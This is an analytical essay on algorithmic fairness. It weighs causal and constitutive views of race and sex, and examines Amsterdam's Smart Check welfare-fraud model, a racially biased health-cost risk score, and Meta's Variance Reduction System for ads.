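*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the objection to sex by distinguishing causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock would exist even if the window didn't. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms constitute a water molecule, which cannot exist without them. Mass, the Pope and the resurrection likewise constitute Catholicism. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but a religion with none of them would not be Catholicism, so nobody could use it to measure the effect of being Catholic "alone".

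Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, yet within departments women did about as well as men, because more women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. Pearl's causal diagram of the case has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department, and he holds the department fixed to isolate the direct effect. This assumes modularity, meaning that someone could alter one arrow without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption for sex, because the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. They argue that if as many women as men applied to study mathematics, being a woman would mean something different, so we could learn little about actual discrimination from admissions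 in that world.

Another example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no wider social importance. If schools began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. Sex discrimination is therefore a distinctive wrong because of the same social differences that the causal modeller tries to hold constant.

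This explains well why sex discrimination matters more than a dislike of earlobes, but the comparison within departments is still useful. A dean can learn from it that retraining admissions committees would probably not close the gap, though not whether the university should pay for more places in the subjects that women choose.

Kohler-Hausmann instead defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She treats it as a thick ethical concept, one that, like brutality, both describes an act and evaluates it. She deliberately leaves open what makes an act objectionable, so an auditor needs a further moral theory to apply the definition. In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) offer one possible standard, which is whether an algorithm's use worsens or reduces existing racial stratification. This is much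 harder to measure than an error rate.

### The résumé experiment

To test employers for racial discrimination, researchers send them invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Some names are more common among white Americans and others among Black Americans, and the researchers assign the names to résumés at random. Suppose they send 1,000 applications with each kind of name, and employers call back 100 of the "white" applicants and 65 of the "Black" ones. Qualifications do not explain a gap that large, because on average they are the same for both groups.

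This experiment did not change anyone's race, so the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin treat the employer as the subject and the employer's perception of race as the treatment. Kusner and colleagues likewise describe swapping names as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race. On this reading, the 35 missing callbacks measure how perceived race affects employers' decisions, and researchers do not need to settle what race is.

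Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that researchers still need a theory of what employers perceive. Studies have found that distinctively Black names also lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. A researcher who chooses names that suggest the same social class is right to do so if those assumptions are separate from perceiving someone as Black, but if they are part of it, she has removed part of the effect she set out to measure.

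They compare the researcher to an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist can study the belief without sharing it, which is a concession to Greiner and Rubin. She can show people a woman in a pointed hat waving a stick and record whether they scream. But to interpret the screams, she has to know whether people see a woman in an odd hat or a witch casting a spell.

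Both sides can accept that the difference in callbacks reveals discrimination. On the counterfactual view, it does so because the perception of race caused it. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, it does so because people with these qualifications deserve the same response, whatever employers associate with their names.

The two views diverge more sharply over a study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the alleged offences, earlier arrests and other recorded details matched. The researchers took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that matching records do not make two people alike. Police arrest Black people more often, so a prosecutor might find a clean record more impressive in a Black arrestee than in a white one. Whether equal charging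 rates are fair then depends on how far prosecutors should take this into account.

That is a sound objection to reading the result as purely statistical. But the critics could reinterpret almost any result in this way, so to test their view, they would have to say before seeing the data which charging rates they would accept as fair.

### What the objection leaves intact

Anyone with the records can check ProPublica's main finding on COMPAS by counting the Black and white defendants who had high scores but did not reoffend. This does not require imagining anyone with a different race. The objection applies to claims about what race caused, not to observed disparities like this one.

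But it does affect how people explain such disparities. If race consists partly of where people live, a postcode in a segregated city is more than a neutral feature that correlates with race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that nobody can separate direct from indirect discrimination by asking whether race itself, or only something correlated with it, produced an outcome. The law could still distinguish them another way, for instance by whether a rule names a group.

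Kusner and colleagues think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. For them, changing race in a model is shorthand for a bundle of more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. This is a reasonable defence if modellers list the changes, because switching a person's name and address is a different test from switching their name, address and schooling.

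Some researchers diagram the paths from race to an outcome, sort them into fair and unfair, and block only the unfair ones. A follow-up essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that this method still begins by switching race at the top of the diagram. But it does require researchers to show which paths they consider fair, so other people can challenge their choices. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the switch by keeping each person's race as it is and considering what different starting conditions would have led to a different outcome.

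Race can be a social construction and still have measurable effects. Hanna and colleagues criticise a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace official racial categories with "race-like" groups that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation. They argue that people do sort one another by race, and that groups based on housing might not suit a study of policing or employment.

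### Measuring places as well as people

If part of the harm lies in people's surroundings, researchers can try to measure those surroundings directly. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with social determinants, which are conditions of a place or institution that affect the people in it. A social determinant must describe a whole context and vary largely because of social forces such as investment or policy. The context's boundaries must also be independent of the characteristics of the people inside it. School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies, but the postcode itself does not, because it is only a label and a government cannot improve it as it can school funding.

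Tang and colleagues combined 2023 US census data for California with an index that ranks areas by deprivation, then compared the incomes of African American women.

| Deprivation of the area | Median annual income |
|---|---|
| Low | $38,000 |
| Medium | $23,800 |
| High | $18,800 |

An audit that treats African American women as one group would miss these differences. But the figures do not show that the areas caused them. The index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage, so deprived areas have lower incomes partly by definition, and people with more money can move to less deprived areas.

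Tang and colleagues' medical data are more informative. They analysed about 54,000 breast-screening records from one American healthcare system between 2012 and 2022. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than white women in the least deprived areas, although the system's guideline was the same everywhere. Tang and colleagues also simulated first screenings for 10,000 women in the poor region. Screening caught an average of 1,367 cancers early when the women followed that region's actual pattern of ages, and 1,461, about 7 per cent more, when they followed the richer region's pattern. The simulation assumes reliable repeat screenings, and Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that structural barriers caused the delay.

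They also proved that, in their model of college admissions, a quota for minority students can leave non-minority applicants from a poor region facing tougher competition than minority applicants from a rich one. This becomes more likely as the quota grows and as the gap between the regions narrows. But the model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation within a region, so it leaves out discrimination inside schools, which a racial quota might be meant to offset.

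This work shows that researchers can measure some of the structure that individual records omit, but it does not settle the dispute about race. Tang and colleagues define race as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual". Kohler-Hausmann could accept every figure and still reply that the measured schools and clinics are part of what race is.

### Categories and controls

The dispute matters most when an auditor chooses categories. The Broward County data behind the COMPAS debate listed each defendant as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other, so no one could be recorded as both Black and Hispanic. One of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned these labels. Police elsewhere may record race based on what people say about themselves, state documents or an officer's impression, and one person's race can differ between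 records in the same jurisdiction.

Impressions of race can also depend on other attributes in the table. In an experiment that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes, and as Black if the clothes were low-status. If officers fill in the race column by sight, it may therefore partly record how poor someone looks. Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin tone to avoid unstable racial labels. This method suits a test of cameras better than a test of lenders, who may never see a borrower's face.

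In the invented city, 8 of the 80 native-born applicants with faultless applications were wrongly flagged. Suppose 20 of those 80 had immigrant parents, including 5 of the 8 who were wrongly flagged.

| Applicants with faultless files | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16 of 60 | 27% |
| Native-born, immigrant parents | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Native-born, native-born parents | 3 of 60 | 5% |

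The original table counted the second generation as native-born, a group whose overall rate was 10 per cent, so it did not show that the program treated them almost exactly like immigrants. Twenty people are too few for a firm conclusion, but without the extra category nobody would know to investigate. Likewise, an auditor cannot use a gender column with only "male" and "female" to find out how a program treats non-binary people.

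The auditor also has to decide which differences to "control for", which means comparing only people who are alike in those respects. Suppose 40 of the 60 immigrants submitted foreign documents and the program wrongly flagged 16 of them, while 20 of the 80 native-born applicants submitted foreign documents and it wrongly flagged 8 of them. It wrongly flagged nobody else. The rate of wrongful flags is then 40 per cent in both groups among people with foreign documents and zero among everyone else, so an auditor who controls for foreign documents finds no gap.

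Both results are correct. The controlled comparison is useful because it locates the problem and suggests a remedy, such as training staff to read foreign documents. But it doesn't show that the program treats immigrants fairly, since needing foreign documents is a large part of what being an immigrant means in a welfare office. Whether to control for foreign documents depends on whether the office may fairly treat them as grounds for suspicion.

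Controlling for a variable can also hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. Kohler-Hausmann discusses a US case in which an expert compared what happened to Latino and other drivers in 20,059 traffic stops. The judge thought the expert should have accounted for factors such as drivers' attitudes towards the police. But a hostile officer may provoke a bad attitude, or report one to justify an arrest. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, similarly warns that people may come to see segregated neighbourhoods as natural if they ignore the housing policies that helped create them. An auditor who controls for neighbourhood without considering that history could make the same mistake.

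### What would narrow the disagreement

Researchers could settle part of the dispute about perception by varying an applicant's name and signs of social class separately. They could then measure how much of the gap in callbacks disappears when a résumé with a typically Black name shows a wealthy background. This would show how far employers use names to guess class, but not whether they are entitled to act on the guess.

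Auditors could record how each person's category was assigned and repeat their analysis using people's own descriptions of themselves when available. They could also publish results with and without each control variable and explain why they consider that variable a fair basis for different treatment. Advocates of counterfactual fairness could list what changes in their models when they switch someone's race, and check whether a program still passes under competing assumptions.

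Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose "constitutive diagrams" that map the practices and beliefs that make up a category, but their 2020 paper only outlines the idea. A finished diagram for a real dataset would make their case much more persuasive, especially if it led an auditor to choose different categories or controls and find a harm that the usual methods had missed.

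## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023 Amsterdam developed a welfare model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), using the methods that advocates of debiasing recommend. The city measured the model's errors for each group, corrected the training data and then tested the revised model on real applicants. It also let journalists examine the model and its results, which few public agencies have done. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

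Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of their investigations. Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection, since people who are overpaid may have to pay the money back.

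The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score.

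The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Goelzer (2024) lists its reasons in *Slimme Check*, an account on the city's research platform. The Participation Council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. It also objected to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, when officials had planned to start the pilot.

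### The first model's errors

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model and found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. Lighthouse Reports published the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: among all members of the group, share wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
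| False positive rate: among people with nothing to investigate, share wrongly flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate: among people flagged, share wrongly flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on them were wrong more often, but against non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. As in the COMPAS dispute, the results differ because the two groups have different base rates, which can be worked out from the table. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group with nothing to investigate, which is 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent of Dutch ones. The city considered the applications of the remaining 60 and 47 per cent worth investigating.

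Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It rejected the false discovery rate on the grounds that it measures the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. That argument is reasonable, but it is at least as good a reason to equalise the false positive rate. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 per cent, those with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for their Dutch counterparts.

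The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

### Reweighting by nationality

To correct the model, the developers reweighed its training data. Among past applications labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications labelled not worth investigating, they did the reverse. They did not try to correct for gender or any other characteristic.

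In tests, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After reweighting, the two false positive shares were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, a gap the city had not looked for, and reweighting widened it.

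Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about side effects of this kind. He wrote that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, and one that was fair to migrant women might be unfair to those in certain postcodes. A city can test for some of these combinations, but the groups soon become too small for reliable results.

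### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, and Openresearch.amsterdam, the platform that carries Goelzer's account, from April to August. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July, with an end date in September. An April start is more likely because both of the city's accounts give it, and Lighthouse's dates may cover only part of the pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the project, and the city council agreed the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, which appears to be a mistake.

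Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, which replaced the caseworkers' first screening. Enforcement staff then checked whether each flagged application needed an investigation, which protected applicants from a fully automated decision. But replacing the first screening left the city without a comparison group of applications screened by caseworkers over the same months.

According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, and about the same share of them found a problem as before. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The first model had wrongly flagged men more often than women, and non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

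Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight on the model's performance because it is more detailed and rests on error counts for each group. But Lighthouse depended on the city for those counts. Privacy law barred the city from releasing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. The accounts differ less on whether the city could rule out discrimination, the question that decided the project's fate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not say with certainty that the model did not discriminate, although he wanted another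 12 months to improve it.

### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

Lighthouse Reports writes that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. This happened in Amsterdam, where reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives and widened the gap in false discovery rates. But Chouldechova's theorem does not make this trade-off inevitable. It rules out only equality on all these measures at once, and leaves open whether several gaps can shrink together.

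The first model's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, it would have removed the same share of correct and mistaken flags, so the false discovery rate would have stayed the same.

| | Non-Dutch, as flagged | Non-Dutch, after the draw | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
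| False positive rate | 43.9% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| False negative rate | 40.8% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Four of the gaps shrink and none grows. The city should not adopt this as a policy, because it would miss more mistakes and treat people differently by nationality. But the result shows that when one gap widens after a correction, the widening may not be mathematically unavoidable. The developer may have chosen a poor correction, and it is worth looking for a better one. No theorem requires a correction for nationality to harm parents. Whether it does depends on how nationality and parenthood are related in the data and on how the retrained model uses the features.

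### Why there were too many flags

Investigations increased because of the training data. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the real population. A model trained on such records will greatly overestimate how many cases merit investigation.

The size of the effect can be estimated by assuming that exactly half the training records were worth investigating, and that a score of 0.56, the model's threshold, meant a 56 per cent chance that a training record was one of them. The odds at the threshold were then 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7 per cent of real applications are worth investigating, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9 per cent. To find applications with a 56 per cent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The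 calculation also assumes that the caseworkers' 7 per cent was right and that the applications differed from the training records in no other way.

Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. If so, the extra investigations resulted from an ordinary engineering mistake and are weak evidence about whether debiasing can work.

### Why the bias changed direction

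The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have been too strong for the people who applied during the pilot. The developers had fitted it to a gap in older files, and if that gap was smaller among the new applicants, the same weights would have biased the model in the opposite direction.

Simulations show that reweighting can shift errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without reweighting on 3,000 artificial datasets for each of several combinations of group size and base rate. Reweighting narrowed the gaps between groups in flagging and false negative rates, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the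 apparent improvement. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case can mean a patient goes without treatment. In a welfare office, a missed case is someone inspectors leave alone, so the group with the higher base rate may benefit. The other group may be harmed, because reweighting also makes the model more likely to flag its members. Amsterdam could have reached an equal false positive share by flagging fewer faultless migrants, more faultless Dutch people, or both. These outcomes are very different for the people concerned, but comparing the two shares would not distinguish them.

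Overcorrecting for nationality cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the gender gap also reversed. The developers had not corrected for gender, and the reweighted model still disadvantaged men when they tested it on the older files. Another factor must have contributed, such as a different mix of applicants in the pilot, a change in how staff checked the flags, or chance.

Chance could plausibly explain the gap between men and women. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, a model that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women would show a relative difference of 22 per cent. Even if both groups had the same true risk of being wrongly flagged, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. With shares of 20 and 24.4 per cent, the relative difference would be the same, but a gap at least that large would appear only about one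 time in thirty. The 22 per cent figure alone therefore does not show that the model was biased against women. Lighthouse also compared several characteristics, including age, citizenship and parenthood, which increased the likelihood of finding at least one gap by chance. This uncertainty fits the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive.

Another possible cause is the labels, which Amsterdam knew to be partly subjective. In the pilot, city staff decided which flags were mistaken. If they found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants' files, they would have counted fewer flags on those applicants as mistakes. The model would then have seemed biased against Dutch nationals because the staff were biased against non-Dutch applicants. The published figures neither support this explanation nor rule it out. A fair test would require several people to judge the same files without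 knowing the applicants' nationality.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, refers to studies that had found discrimination and racism within the municipal organisation. An outside commission was also examining an anonymous message about racism in the welfare department. These were reasons to take seriously the possibility that staff discriminated when judging applications, though they do not establish that staff did. Someone who takes the discrimination approach would want to know whether this happened before trusting staff judgements as a measure of the model's errors.

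### Whether the city chose the wrong purpose

De Zwart accepts that the city used every tool recommended for responsible AI, but still calls the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government has the right to use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and asks why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, and other advocates would have preferred the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living, burdensome paperwork, and officials' distrust of recipients.

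This objection does not explain the pilot's figures, but it would apply even to a model with perfectly balanced errors. Its weakness is that Amsterdam had to check applications somehow, and someone who is overpaid because of an honest mistake can end up in debt. The Participation Council called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but Smart Check was looking for serious errors of any kind, which may be more common than fraud.

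Groot Wassink points out in his letter that Dutch social security law treats every breach of the duty to provide information as fraud. Amsterdam wanted to stop calling people fraudsters over small mistakes and to reduce their fines, but a city spokesperson said in 2025 that the national system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". A more accurate model would have identified more people to punish under that system, unless the city used the findings to help them correct their applications. The likely benefit of Smart Check therefore depended on rules that its developers could not change.

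The argument over purpose continued in June 2026, when Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and urged agencies to stop using them in the meantime, as van Trigt reported in Binnenlands Bestuur (*Amnesty International*, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, surveyed the methods and guidelines that Dutch public bodies have adopted, including Amsterdam's 2022 *Fairness Handbook*, in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026). In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks a careful agency could use such algorithms in some cases. She also wonders whether they are worth the expense, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first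 place. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

### Returning to the caseworkers

Critics of the project thought the city was right to stop. Its own test had not shown that the model was fair or more useful than the existing process, and the people under scrutiny had opposed it from the start. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Bodaar, the welfare policy adviser who had helped plan the project, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again.

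After the city stopped the model, applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that returning to the old process was also a decision, since that process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials, and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' biases systematically. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always maintained this.

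Berkers and Chen have a strong point about the comparison, but it does not mean the city should have kept the model. On Lighthouse's figures, Smart Check led to more investigations without finding errors in a larger share of them, so it would have exposed more families to wrongful suspicion. When it dropped the model, the city lost a reason to keep measuring bias. It had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still contains the claims from before the pilot that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

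In his letter, Groot Wassink describes a more useful plan. He concedes that the city cannot prevent bias in the handling of applications, because everyone has biases, and proposes a trial in which inspectors still follow up suspicious signs but also check some cases at random. The random checks would let the city estimate how common mistakes are in each group, including among people who had aroused no suspicion. The developers of Smart Check had no such estimate when they set their threshold.

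## Corrections tested in health care, advertising, education and language models

Amsterdam's pilot left no way to tell which of several possible explanations for the model's errors was right. Researchers studying other systems have sometimes had better data or been able to run a system with and without its correction. Their results differ widely. One health score became much fairer after its manufacturer changed the target variable, while some corrections to a college's predictions made struggling students less likely to get help.

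### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

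The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the insurance claims used to calculate the scores, the patients' later costs, and medical records with diagnoses and test results. Outside researchers rarely get all of this data. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

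At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The developers had left race out of the model, but the disparity arose because the model predicted patients' total medical costs. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

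Let R be the score, C a patient's costs and H the number of chronic conditions. At a given score, the averages (E) were

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

The score was calibrated for cost but not for illness. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs, which they were built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

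To estimate how many Black patients the software had passed over, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A new model would not achieve that increase, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which software has to predict, and never moved sick white patients up from below the cutoff.

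Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained three new models on the same records, changing only the target variable. The table shows the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
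| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs, but it was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters when a programme partly aims to save money. Training on avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, is a compromise, since care management mainly tries to prevent such crises.

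Doctors did little to offset the original score. Black people made up 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled. If the hospital had ignored race and drawn patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. After adjusting for risk score, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The paper calls this a first step. The researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the score, which would benefit patients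 only if hospitals used it.

According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, New York officials told the insurer UnitedHealth to show that its Impact Pro program was not discriminatory or stop using it. In November 2026, an audit of the case, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, supported the original explanation. It compared two simple models that were identical except that one was trained to predict cost and the other illness. Predicting illness instead of cost reduced the racial gap by about 0.47 chronic conditions, among patients who had 1.35 on average.

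Advocates of both approaches can cite this case. For advocates of debiasing, it is close to ideal because the researchers measured a disparity, traced it to one decision, changed that decision and measured again. The new model needed neither race as an input nor a separate threshold for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable".

Someone who takes the discrimination approach would point to the reasons Black patients' costs were lower, which changing the target variable does not address. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study beside a comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who write that systemic racism has impeded Black patients' access to treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including poor transport, a lack of child care, doctors' different perceptions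 of Black patients, and distrust of medicine. Some studies trace this distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In one trial that assigned doctors at random, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

The new target may have part of the same problem. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions can also understate illness in people with poor access to care. The blood tests partly resolve this concern for the original finding, but not for a model trained on the count. Even so, the software had added an obstacle to treatment for people who already faced many, and the manufacturer could remove most of that obstacle even while the others remained.

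### Meta's correction to housing advertisements

A housing advertisement can reach mostly one race or sex even when the advertiser asks for a mixed audience, because the platform's software decides which eligible users see it. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination of this kind. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements.

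The system starts from the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all the advertisements shown to these users went to men and to women, and to each of four racial groups. It then compares those shares with the audience that the new advertisement is actually reaching. For sex, the gap between them, which the settlement calls variance, is

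½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If men and women each make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience, but 40 per cent of showings go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is 10 per cent. This is the proportion of showings that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

To reduce the variance, Meta changes the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Each competing advertisement gets a value:

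total value = bid × estimated chance that the user will respond + quality score

Meta normally sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf, within a fixed budget. VRS multiplies that bid by a number that rises or falls as the advertisement runs. If too few men are seeing a housing advertisement, VRS can raise the bid for users who resemble the missing audience or lower it for others.

The part of the system that makes this choice uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the variance, but does not receive the user's race or sex. Meta does need group data to measure the variance, and it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that if VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly. Its designers have in effect found proxies for sex and race and used them to reduce a disparity.

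Meta's paper *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its Variance Reduction System (VRS) significantly reduced variance in simulations and live tests. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS by buying advertisements. They ran each one twice, once declared as a housing advertisement, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Because Meta does not allow undeclared housing advertisements, they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records and made up of equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

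Six advertisements, two characteristics and three audiences gave 36 pairs. Without VRS, racial variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs used to test it. With VRS, it fell below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was below 5 per cent in most pairs even without VRS.

This supports Meta's claim, though less strongly than it first appears. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran under VRS. Those advertisements were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test shows convincingly that VRS made the audiences of very different advertisements more alike, but an outsider cannot confirm that those audiences matched the eligible audience.

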